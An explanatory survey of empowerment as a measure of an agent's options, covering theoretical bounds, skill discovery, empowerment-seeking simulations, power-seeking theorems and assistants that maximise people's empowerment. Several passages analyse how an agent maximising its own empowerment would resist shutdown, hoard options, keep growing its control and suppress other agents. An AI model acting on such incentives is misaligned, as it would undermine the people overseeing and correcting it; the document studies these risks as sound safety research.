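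The variance of each state's reward equals the number of states, so the results stay the same if a designer describes the world more finely by splitting every state in two. If the variance were fixed, the independent rewards of the two halves would partly cancel out.

The proof starts from the fact that the best skill is at least as good as the better of two alternatives, a particular skill and a random choice among skills. The gain from taking the better of the two depends on how much their futures differ. The proof then shows that skills cannot carry much mutual information unless their futures differ.

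For the working switch, the guaranteed return is 0.34 and the actual average is 0.80. For a panel with a hundred buttons, each leading to a different place, the guaranteed return is 2.3 and the actual average is 25. The guarantee is therefore most informative when an agent has firm control over a few outcomes, as Ji and colleagues also found in their tests.

A stronger result holds if actions never fail and only the final state counts. The robot on the open floor can reach 61 cells in five steps, so it picks the best of 61 random rewards, while the robot in the corner picks the best of 21. The robot on the open floor does better on average, whatever distribution the rewards come from. But the advantage is modest. With normally distributed rewards, the best of 61 averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 21 averages 1.9.

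Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, had already proved a related bound for a person with a machine assistant. The bound also assumes evenly spread rewards, along with a long horizon, a world where every state is reachable, and a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Because of this bound, Song and colleagues expected effective empowerment to track the general ability of language-model agents.

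Song and colleagues, whose mixed results were described earlier, also compared effective empowerment with simpler measures of variety. On τ-bench, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward, while the variety of states visited had a correlation of −0.71. The more capable models used fewer different commands. This suggests that influence matters more than variety, although the test covered only three models on two kinds of task.

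### More empowerment, less reward

A lower bound is not enough to tell which of two states is better, because the state with the lower guarantee may have the higher return. Ji and colleagues give an example that works like a choice between two lifts. One lift has two buttons and always stops at the right floor. The other has three buttons and stops at the right floor 23 times in 30, and otherwise at either of the other two floors with equal probability. The reliable lift gives 1 bit of empowerment and the unreliable one gives 0.57 bits, but the unreliable one has the higher average return, 0.95 against 0.80.

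This comparison depends on how one scales the rewards. Ji and colleagues set the variance to the number of floors each lift serves, which makes the rewards more spread out for the second lift. Someone choosing between two lifts in the same building would expect the same variance on every floor. With a variance of one, the reliable lift comes out slightly ahead. But the reversal returns if the three-button lift is a little more reliable:

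| Lift | Empowerment | Return, variance equal to number of floors | Return, variance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, always right | 1.00 bits | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three buttons, right 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three buttons, right 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

The two measures disagree because they treat errors differently. An occasional wrong floor reduces the passenger's reward only on the trips when it happens. It reduces mutual information more, because an observer who sees where the passenger arrives cannot be sure which button they pressed, even on successful trips. A passenger who cares about reaching a good floor may reasonably accept some unreliability in return for a third choice.

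### Differences too small to matter

Ji and colleagues show that, in continuous worlds, an agent can have any number of perfectly distinguishable skills that all end within a tiny region. If reward changes only gradually with position, these skills all earn nearly the same reward, so the information they carry can grow without limit while the choice among them makes little difference.

For example, suppose a robot can place a pen on any of a million points within a millimetre of a mark, and the reward changes by at most one unit per metre. The robot has about 20 bits of empowerment, but the best point is worth at most 0.002 units more than the worst. A robot that can only choose between two points five metres apart has one bit, but one point could be worth five units more than the other. Adding points can raise the first robot's empowerment without limit, even if the region and the value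 of the choice become arbitrarily small.

The result applies only to rewards that change gradually. A difference of one degree on the dial of a safe may decide whether the door opens. Whether small differences matter therefore depends on the goals, which the formula for empowerment leaves out.

The problem also affects practical training. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a simulated four-legged robot called Ant learned to strike different poses on the spot instead of walking. Slightly different joint angles were enough for an observer to tell the skills apart, and poses are easier to learn than walking. Mutual information does not change when the states are measured on a larger or smaller scale, so it does not favour large movements.

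Researchers had often dealt with this by counting only the robot's position on the floor, which produces walking but ignores everything else the robot could do. Park and colleagues instead rewarded each skill for moving the robot as far as possible in a direction specific to that skill, measured across all the variables that describe the robot. Their method covered more of the state space than earlier ones in five simulated environments and earned more reward on seven later tasks. However, the designer must still choose how to measure distance. If joint angles are in degrees and position is in metres, bending a knee may count as moving farther than crossing the room.

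### When some states matter more than others

The guarantee also weakens if goals depend more on some differences between states than on others. Ji and colleagues replace the evenly spread rewards with a distribution in which rewards can be correlated and some can vary more than others. This multiplies the guaranteed return by the square root of the smallest variance along any direction, where a direction is a weighted combination of the states' rewards. If any such combination never varies, the guarantee falls to zero.

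The actual return can also fall to zero, as it would for the panel with a thousand equally useful shades of dim blue. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of skills, even if the total variance of the rewards stays fixed. Song and colleagues give the everyday example of a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

Treating all states equally can also favour some goals over others, depending on how the designer divides the world into states. A model that records a robot's position to the millimetre in the kitchen but only to the metre elsewhere has far more states for the kitchen. Drawing a separate reward for each state then amounts to assuming that most goals concern the kitchen.

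### Preparing by learning skills

An agent could also learn a set of skills in advance, rather than wait in a good state, and use whichever suits its goal. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that even if skill discovery maximised mutual information perfectly, it would not learn the best possible behaviour for every reward, although each skill it learned would be the best for some reward.

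An agent can learn at most as many distinct skills as there are states, however many the designer asks for, except in special cases where many skills are exactly the same distance from the centre. But the number of behaviours that are best for some reward can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. In a grid of 25 cells with five actions, the agent would learn at most 25 skills, while up to 5²⁵ behaviours, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, might each be the best for some goal. Picking the best learned skill will therefore often give a worse result than learning the task directly.

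Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average of these skills is, in one sense, the best starting point for further learning. Their penalty for adapting to a new reward is the shortfall in return plus the divergence between the agent's old and new distributions of states. Starting from the average of the skills minimises this penalty for the worst-case reward. The minimum equals the maximum mutual information, so it is *higher* for an agent with more empowerment, which has more possible futures to adapt to. The proof assumes that the agent can switch directly to a new distribution of states, without having to discover which actions produce it.

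Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, used ordinary learning algorithms to train some agents in a gridworld to seek cells with high empowerment and others to spread their visits evenly over the states, as Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem suggests. They then trained a separate copy of each agent to reach each possible goal cell. With a simple learning algorithm, both groups learned faster than agents that started from scratch, and the empowerment-seeking agents learned fastest. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the worst possible goal and an idealised way of learning.

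The benefit depended on the algorithm and the horizon. Empowerment training made no clear difference to agents that used PPO, a more advanced algorithm. A horizon of 32 steps was too long for this grid, for the reason Salge and colleagues had given, and very short horizons also helped less. Schneider and colleagues got the best results by adding up empowerment over many horizons, with less weight on longer ones. The conditions were favourable to the hypothesis, because every goal was a single cell and every cell counted equally.

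### Which goals does empowerment prepare for?

Some states can be ranked without any assumptions about the agent's goals. If an agent can bring about every future from one state that it could from another, and some more, the first state is at least as good for every goal. For example, owning a corkscrew is at least as good as not owning one if storing it is no burden, because the owner can leave it unused. Empowerment never ranks the first state below the second, because a set of futures cannot have a smaller radius than a set it contains.

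In most choices, no single option is best for every goal. If a robot's charger is in the corner of a large room, the robot can reach it within five steps from the corner but not from the middle of the floor. The middle is better only on average, and calculating that average requires assumptions about how likely different goals are and how much they matter. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over the states in the model. Theorems on power-seeking use similar symmetry assumptions to show that agents tend to prefer states with more options.

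Human goals are not spread evenly. People are much more likely to want a house dry than flooded, and most do not care about a millimetre's difference in where a pen lands. Outside cases like the corkscrew, the claim that empowerment is useful for any goal is therefore false. It holds only on average, in worlds with a limited number of states, each equally likely to matter. Someone who knows roughly which goals are likely can do better by calculating the average return over those goals, because empowerment gives only a lower bound on that average.

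## What would an agent do if its own empowerment were its goal?

In simple simulations, agents that maximise their own empowerment have balanced poles, ridden bicycles and avoided enemies. Groups of these agents can come into conflict, because one agent often gains control by reducing another's. A more capable agent with this goal would also have reason to keep increasing what it controls, but little reason to use that control for anything.

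### Balancing without being told to

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on three simulated balancing tasks. The agent always moved to the next state with the highest estimated empowerment and had no other goal.

In one task, a motor had to raise a hanging pendulum but was too weak to do so in a single movement. The agent could apply five turning forces and had a horizon of three steps. It swung the pendulum back and forth to build up speed, raised it, and kept it upright. A controller explicitly designed to reach the upright position as fast as possible behaved almost identically.

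In another task, a bicycle moved at constant speed and fell if it leaned more than 12 degrees. After a fall, no action had any effect, so empowerment was zero. The agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the remaining cases no rider could have prevented a fall.

The hardest task used a simulated gymnast who hangs from a bar and can bend only at the hips. The agent swung up into a handstand and held it. One of its three actions was a ready-made balancing controller, which helped but worked only very close to the handstand. Jung and colleagues also chose the horizon and the amount of noise for each task by trial and error. Too little noise makes every sequence of actions seem to have a distinct result, while too much makes the results hard to tell apart.

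The pendulum agent then had to learn how the pendulum moved. It settled into its final behaviour after three attempts, compared with 23 to 165 for a standard learning algorithm that also had to discover the goal. The standard algorithm eventually did better at that goal. The comparison was uneven because the empowerment agent's model could generalise between nearby positions, while the standard algorithm learned about each cell of a grid separately.

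Jung and colleagues point out that these are all survival tasks, in which failure means losing control. If the task had been to hold the pendulum at a slant, the agent would have failed. The results therefore show that empowerment suits tasks that consist mostly of staying in control.

### Several agents at once

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* reports what happens when such agents affect one another. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent used a motor to turn its own pendulum and measured its empowerment over that pendulum's angle, with a horizon of 1.3 seconds. The researchers varied the strength of each motor.

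When one agent was much stronger, it usually reached the upright position and held the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright at once, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Because the other agent's pushes count as noise, an agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a state where the other has less influence over it.

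When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent reached the upright position even with some motors that were too weak to get it there alone. A stronger right-hand agent made this possible in more cases.

The other experiment used the simulated flock of 125 agents. Each agent moved at constant speed, tended to align with its neighbours, and could adjust its own turning. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and the agents' average empowerment over their own headings fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

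In the same paper, 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of one leader. They aligned with each other while the leader moved against them, so they gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's.

These results depend on what the agents sense. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner (2019), agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach flocked together instead of splitting up. The 2026 experiments also use the linear approximation and have each agent choose its next action as if the others would do nothing. They show that conflict can arise without any hostile goal, but not how often it would arise among agents that anticipate each other.

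### Options as a means to other goals

An agent may seek options even if its goal has nothing to do with them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for agents that pursue their goals perfectly.

Suppose a robot must leave a hallway through one of two doors, each of which locks behind it. The left door leads to a study with no other exit. The right door leads to a lobby, where the robot can stay, or go on to a workshop or a library and stay there. Each room has its own fixed reward per step, and the robot maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so it will go to the room with the highest reward and stay.

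If the four rooms have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. The study has the highest reward in 6 of these and a room on the right has it in the other 18, so most assignments favour the right door. The same result follows without listing the assignments, because whenever the study has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the lobby's makes the right door better. Each assignment that favours the left door therefore has its own partner that favours the right, and some that favour the right have no such partner.

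The theorem extends this argument to larger worlds. Suppose the set of long-run outcomes available through one action contains a copy of the set available through another, meaning that relabelling states in pairs can match every outcome in the smaller set to one in the larger set. Suppose also that the two sets share no states with each other or with the remaining relevant outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

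Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as the average reward it could earn across many possible goals, leaving out the reward for the state it starts in. If each room's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, the study has a power of 0.5 and the lobby has 0.75, the expected value of the highest of three draws.

The result applies to shutdown because a switched-off agent usually cannot reach any other state. If the agent could either be switched off or settle in any of a thousand other states, shutdown is the best outcome in only one in 1,001 assignments of distinct rewards. Similarly, most reward functions for the video game Pac-Man favour avoiding immediate death, though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

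These proportions are not probabilities that a real system will behave this way, because the theorem weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees its whole state and behaves optimally. The general version concerns average reward over an unlimited future. Related results for agents that discount later rewards need stricter symmetries, and irregular chance events can break the symmetry altogether.

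The option that gives an agent more power is not always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example where one route leads to a state with three possible destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. The agent has more power in the state on the first route, but the second route is best for two-thirds of goals because it reaches the reward sooner.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue power. Many arguments for the second claim assume that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising them. Turner and colleagues make the same assumption when they study optimal behaviour, and say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

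### Options as the final goal

If an agent's goal is to maximise its own empowerment, its choice of the right door follows directly from that goal, without a theorem. Its one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits in the lobby, where it can bring about three outcomes, and zero in the study. Turner and colleagues allow for goals that favour the study, and a designer could try to choose one of those, but making empowerment the only goal rules them out.

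After reaching the lobby, a robot seeking empowerment stays there, while a robot seeking reward goes into the workshop if the reward is highest there. Going in means giving up its other options, but those were useful to it only as a way to reach the highest reward.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the two kinds of agent converge. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable theory of its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A related design called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible future. Hayashi and Takahashi write its variational empowerment, an estimate that cannot exceed the true value, as

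variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ)

where π* is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's prediction of its own actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They argue that as the agent learns to act optimally, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero. They conclude that an agent that maximises reward also maximises empowerment.

The argument shows that the estimate approaches the true value, but not that the true value rises. If the study has the highest reward, the optimal robot goes there and stays. The divergence is then zero and the estimate is exact, but the robot's empowerment is also zero. The convergence step also has a gap. Hayashi and Takahashi rely on an earlier result that the agent eventually earns as much reward as the optimal policy, but it could do so by choosing different actions that are equally good.

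If a designer adds empowerment to an agent's goal, the agent can seek power even when power brings no extra reward, so reward alone would not fully explain its motivation.

### Why more is always better

Suppose an agent controls n devices that do not affect each other. For someone who knows all its actions, the remaining uncertainty about the devices is the sum of the uncertainties about each one. The total uncertainty before seeing the actions is at most the sum of the separate uncertainties, and equals that sum if the agent sets each device independently. Subtracting one from the other and taking the maximum gives

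C(all devices) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Ten working switches therefore give 10 bits and twenty give 20. The thousandth switch adds as much as the first, so under this formula an agent never has enough. Most people, by contrast, would value a second corkscrew far less than the first.

The agent also gains more by adding a separate device than by refining an old one. A new two-way switch adds one bit, the same as doubling the number of settings on a dimmer, whether from two to four or from 512 to 1,024.

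The agent must be able to operate its devices, which puts a ceiling on its score. Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, or the logarithm of the number of results that the agent's sensors can distinguish. For example, suppose a robot has five steps in which to act, and each of its hands can flip one switch per step or do nothing. If it can see every switch, its empowerment in bits is:

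| Switches | One hand | Two hands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.32 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 14.41 | 19.23 |

With one hand, doubling the number of switches adds only about five bits, because the robot has time to flip only five of them. A second hand or working twice as fast would remove most of this limit. If the robot could see only some of the switches, better sensors would help too. The agent therefore has a reason to raise each of these limits.

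Salge and colleagues describe a similar hypothesis about evolution, that adaptation tends to increase an organism's empowerment, for instance through new senses or limbs. But they also say that processing information uses resources, so organisms lose abilities that use more than they are worth, as fish in permanent darkness lose their eyes. Empowerment on its own doesn't take these resources into account.

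The argument for unlimited growth assumes that the measure counts the new devices. If a designer counts only ten particular switches, an eleventh adds nothing unless it helps the agent control those ten. Such a list limits growth, but the designer has to decide what goes on it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent with continuous actions can also raise its score by making its actions larger, and suggests limiting their range.

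In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues add up an agent's empowerment over all future steps, giving later steps less weight. If each step counts 95% as much as the one before, a robot with a steady 5.93 bits scores 119 in total if it runs forever, but only 48 if someone switches it off after ten steps. An agent has no empowerment once it is switched off, so an agent that maximises this total has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever else it controls. This reasoning does not directly apply to a machine that pursues people's power instead of its own, the case Heitzig and Potham study.

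In the game Crafter, Ji and colleagues' empowerment agents learned to avoid or kill zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but not the more complex crafting. The empowerment agents unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without a task reward. This is some evidence that they sought more than survival, although the game is small and the measure counted only their inventory.

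Shortening the horizon over which empowerment is measured may not limit an agent's growth, because the agent can plan further ahead than that horizon. A robot that measures its empowerment over five steps gets no immediate credit for a factory that takes a year to build. But if it adds up its five-step empowerment over the future, it could still spend a year building the factory, because the finished factory would let it do more in any five steps. Jung and colleagues avoided this by having their agents compare only the states one step away. A short horizon also does not prevent conflict, as the pendulums with a horizon of 1.3 seconds showed.

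Another option is to cap the score, so that empowerment above a limit such as 10 bits adds nothing to it. This removes most of the incentive to grow, but not the incentive to keep spares. Suppose each switch has a 10% chance of breaking before the robot next needs it. With ten switches, the robot can expect a capped score of 9 bits. Five spares raise this to 9.997 bits, and further spares would add less than 0.003 in total. A cap therefore works well if each spare carries even a small penalty. It does nothing to make shutdown acceptable, because a robot that is shut down still scores zero.

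Under *soft maximisation*, an agent chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. One version gives each action a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. If β is 1, the robot in the hallway takes the right door three times in four. But an action that leads to 10 more bits would be 1,024 times as likely as the alternative, so this rule restrains the agent least when it has the most to gain. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) applies soft maximisation to people's power instead of the machine's own.

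### Having options without using them

The robot that stays in the lobby has a second problem, which one could call hoarding. It never enters the workshop, because that would reduce its options. Even when using an option would leave its empowerment unchanged, the robot gains nothing by using it. For example, a lamp with a working switch provides one bit of empowerment whether it is on or off, so an agent that values only empowerment has no reason to turn it on.

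Such an agent will give up some options to gain others. In Crafter, it uses up wood to make a crafting table because the table lets it make tools. But it has no reason to stop gaining options and use the ones it has.

The clearest evidence comes from three other tasks in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. Ji and colleagues trained one policy to reach states with high empowerment and a separate set of skills to act from those states. In an arena, the first policy walked a four-legged robot to the centre and kept it there. When only a ball's position counted towards empowerment, the robot walked up to the ball and stayed close. In a task with three blocks, a robotic gripper moved behind them and waited. The robot kicked the ball and the gripper knocked the blocks around only after the program switched to one of the skills. Ji and colleagues describe the first policy as accruing empowerment and the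 skills as spending it.

That division of labour is useful if someone else will supply a goal. A goalkeeper facing a penalty also keeps options open by waiting midway between the posts, but soon has a reason to use one. An agent with no goal beyond empowerment would have no such reason, so it would keep waiting.

Rewarding effective empowerment makes the agent act, but without any purpose. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that becomes stuck flipping a switch with many settings, a problem it calls "camping on a toy". Two agents could also earn high scores by sending each other random messages and giving predictable replies. The article suggests giving agents a limited supply of energy, so that they must leave the toy to recharge, or adding other agents that compete for it. It proposes experiments but reports no results. Even if these measures work, they only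 interrupt the agent without giving it a purpose for its options, and a need for energy could give it another resource to accumulate.

A more direct solution is to add a separate term for near-term value:

score = value of the present state + λ × empowerment

Here λ sets how much a bit of empowerment is worth. Suppose λ is 1, and being in the workshop is worth 2 units per step while being in the lobby is worth nothing. Entering the workshop loses the robot only 1.58 bits per step, so it goes in. Then suppose someone adds three more rooms to the lobby, none better than the workshop. The lobby now has six outcomes and 2.58 bits, which are worth more than the workshop's 2 units, so adding options leads the robot to stay in the lobby and use none of them.

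The near-term term therefore works only while it is large enough to offset the gain in empowerment. Capping empowerment at 1.5 bits would solve the problem in this example, since the robot would enter the workshop however many rooms someone added. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest adjusting the weight over time so that ordinary reward eventually dominates. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage unsafe exploration and gaming of the measure, and they recommend pairing empowerment with measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

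The most cautious approach follows the original phrase "all else being equal" and uses empowerment only to choose between equally good actions. A robot sent to the workshop would go there even if staying in the lobby gave it more options. If two routes were equally good, it would take the one that left it better able to deal with a blocked door. It would also accept shutdown if its task ranked obeying a shutdown order above everything else.

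This rule depends on which options the task scores as equally good. If the score leaves out effects on other people, a robot may treat two routes as tied even though one gives it control of someone else's lamp. Exact ties are also rare when scores are continuous, so a designer would have to decide how close counts as equal. Once a robot has finished its work, all its remaining actions may be tied. Empowerment would then determine everything it did until someone gave it another task, unless the designer also told it to stay still.

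## Can a machine serve people by maximising their empowerment?

A machine that maximises a person's empowerment instead of its own has reason to open doors for them and move obstacles out of their way, even if it doesn't know where they want to go. Researchers have built small assistants on this idea, and several have helped the people or simulated people they worked with. A much more capable machine with the same goal might stop people from using the options it had given them, and no experiment has ruled this out.

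### The case for not learning people's values

Most designs for a helpful machine have it work out what a person wants and then help them get it. This fails if the machine guesses wrong, if the person doesn't know what they want, or if their wishes change. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a machine could skip the guessing. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents with very different final goals want much the same things along the way, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence.
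2. An advanced machine will therefore find some approximation of empowerment useful, whatever its goal.
3. It will also need a model of the world that includes itself and other people.
4. The difference between a selfish machine and an altruistic one then comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

The first step depends mostly on long horizons. Suppose one 20-year-old hopes to own a concert piano eventually and another hopes to own a boat. For the next few decades both need money, health and freedom, so a machine planning for either of them could do nearly the same things. It would need to know which one the person wanted only near the end. Cannell argues that in the limit, as the discount factor approaches 1 and later years count almost as much as the present, planning for a person's empowerment leads to the same actions as planning for their true values. The claim is meant to cover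 a wide class of values, but not all of them.

Cannell also argues that empowerment is safer than a detailed model of human values because values change over time. On this view, the values that differ most from empowerment are the ones people are most likely to outgrow, so a machine that locked in today's version of them could do lasting damage.

The theorems on power-seeking give the first step some support, but only for goals spread evenly over outcomes. The limit also has a drawback. A long enough horizon makes different people's plans look alike partly by delaying when they use their savings. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year, and a pound brings the same benefit whenever someone spends it. If each year counts 94% as much as the one before, waiting a year turns a benefit of 1 into 0.94 × 1.05 = 0.987, so the person should spend now. If each year counts 96% as much, waiting gives 1.008,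 so they should save until the last year of their life, or forever if there is no last year.

The fourth step assumes that a machine can tell what empowering someone would mean in unfamiliar cases. A commenter on the post doubted this, saying they had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. If Cannell is right, people would also find it hard at first to tell a selfish machine from an altruistic one, because both would start by gathering resources and improving themselves. Cannell suggests testing machines in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings.

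### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Before Cannell, Salge and Polani (2017) made a more modest proposal for robots in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Under the three laws, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction, robots must not harm people, must obey them unless this causes harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the other two laws. Salge and Polani point out that robots struggle to apply a word like "harm", and that even courts disagree about what it covers. Language models have since become far better at interpreting such words, but the words are still ambiguous.

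Salge and Polani replace each law with a quantity that a robot could calculate:

| Asimov's aim | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Keep people safe | The person's own empowerment |
| Obey | The influence of the person's actions on the robot |
| Protect itself | The robot's own empowerment |

Suppose a person has a remote control with five keys, one for each move the robot can make on the open floor. If the robot always obeys, the person's one-step influence over its position is 2.32 bits. If it ignores the keys, the influence is zero. But a robot that reliably went north when the person pressed "south" would also score 2.32 bits, because the measure depends only on how predictably the robot responds to the keys.

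Salge and Polani tested these quantities in small proof-of-principle scenarios and did not present them as a complete ethics. They treat the quantities as secondary to the robot's main task, used, for example, to choose between actions that achieve the same result. They also argue that an off-switch is too crude to be the only protection, because a robot that stops suddenly during vital work may hurt someone. To support the link with human wellbeing, they cite research in which people suffered psychologically when their actions had no effect or only random effects.

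### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested the idea with an assistant that received

reward = ordinary reward + c × estimate of the person's empowerment

where c sets the weight of the second term. In a gridworld, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who always tried to walk straight to a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. With the person in the middle of the grid and a block on each side, the results over 100 trials were:

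| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The assistants that inferred the person's goal failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant maximising empowerment would move the block because it restricts the person's movements. But it helped more slowly, so inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

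The other experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's inputs. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the lander's final position over ten randomly chosen flights. Variance measures variety instead of control, so random gusts of wind would raise the score. It also doesn't distinguish the player's influence from the copilot's, since both steer the same craft.

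Twenty people played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on this bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without. They also rated the task easier with the bonus, but the difference in how much control they felt was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

The copilot's reward depended on landing at the right site as well as on the player's empowerment, although the copilot could not see the site and had to infer it from the player's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues also chose c by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 and keeping the one that performed best, which required knowing that landing was the goal. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

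### Learning to help by watching

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) designed a helper that maximises the "choice" of another agent, the leader. They measured choice in three ways: the number of states the leader might reach within a few steps, the entropy of the leader's later state, or the entropy of its next action. They wanted the helper to learn from observation, without a simulator or a list of the leader's possible actions.

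In one gridworld, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open, and the helper learned to stand there. In another, the apple lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. Cannell notes that a helper with a long horizon got out of the way, but one with a short horizon blocked the entrance because the leader would have few options inside. In a game of tag, helpers that protected the leader's choice did better than helpers trained directly on the leader's success, perhaps because protecting choice gave them more frequent feedback.

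The entropy of the leader's next action is the easiest of the three measures to compute, but also the easiest to raise without helping the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader chooses better actions more often. Suppose it goes to the room with the apple nine times in ten and to an empty room otherwise. The entropy is then 0.47 bits. If the helper threw the apple away, the leader would have no reason to prefer either room, so it would choose each half the time and the entropy would rise to one bit.

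*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes a helper that maximises a person's effective empowerment. Like the method that Song and colleagues later used on language-model agents, it compares predictions of the future made with and without knowledge of the person's action. The helper's reward is

r = [φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)] · ψ(g)

where s is the present state, a_R and a_H are the actions of the robot and the human, and g is the later state. Three neural networks supply φ and φ′, which summarise the future to expect with and without the person's action, and ψ, which summarises the state that actually follows.

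In Du and colleagues' gridworld, the new helper did about as well as Du and colleagues' helper with two blocks. With five or more, the new helper was clearly better, and the older one did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the new helper, 69 with a random helper, 39 with one that inferred the partner's reward, and 5 with the older method. The partner was a program trained to imitate human players, so the experiments included no real people.

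One habit the helper learned was to add an onion to a pot its partner had just started, even when a second pot was nearly full. Finishing the second pot might have produced a meal sooner, but following the partner gave the partner's action more effect, which is what the helper was maximising.

Because effective empowerment depends on a person's habits, this helper would score no higher for repairing a broken switch if its user always flips that switch up every evening. The score also covers only the person being helped, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that such help can reduce a bystander's influence.

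### An assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants that suggest code as someone types. These assistants often suggest a long block that starts well and then goes wrong, and the programmer has to repair it. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

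Their method, called Empower, prepares training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut is the present state.
2. Have a language model read the text after the cut one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and give the probability of each.
3. Convert each probability p into a surprise of −log₂ p bits, and keep a running total.
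4. Keep the longest stretch whose total stays below a threshold η.
5. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the model gives the next five tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Its probability | Total surprise | Probability of the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.03 bits | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 bits | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.26 bits | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.99 bits | 0.25 |
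| 5 | 0.20 | 4.31 bits | 0.05 |

The training example ends after the third token when η is 0.32, the value used in the simulated tests, and after the fourth when η is 4, the value used in the study with people.

The link with empowerment is an upper bound. A person's next token cannot carry more information about the future text than there is uncertainty about the token itself:

I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token) ≈ −log₂ p

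If a model can easily predict what someone will type, typing it gives them little effective empowerment, so the assistant may as well type it for them. Text that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give them much empowerment, though. The name a programmer gives to a variable, for example, may be hard to predict and make almost no difference. The choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to" may be easy to predict and still decide whether the program works. If the assistant makes the usual choice when the unusual one is right, the programmer has to catch the mistake.

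The method needs no ratings from users. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, it requires only "human-written text". In the experiments reported in 2025, however, a language model wrote the training programs, with one attempted solution to each of 4,138 competition problems.

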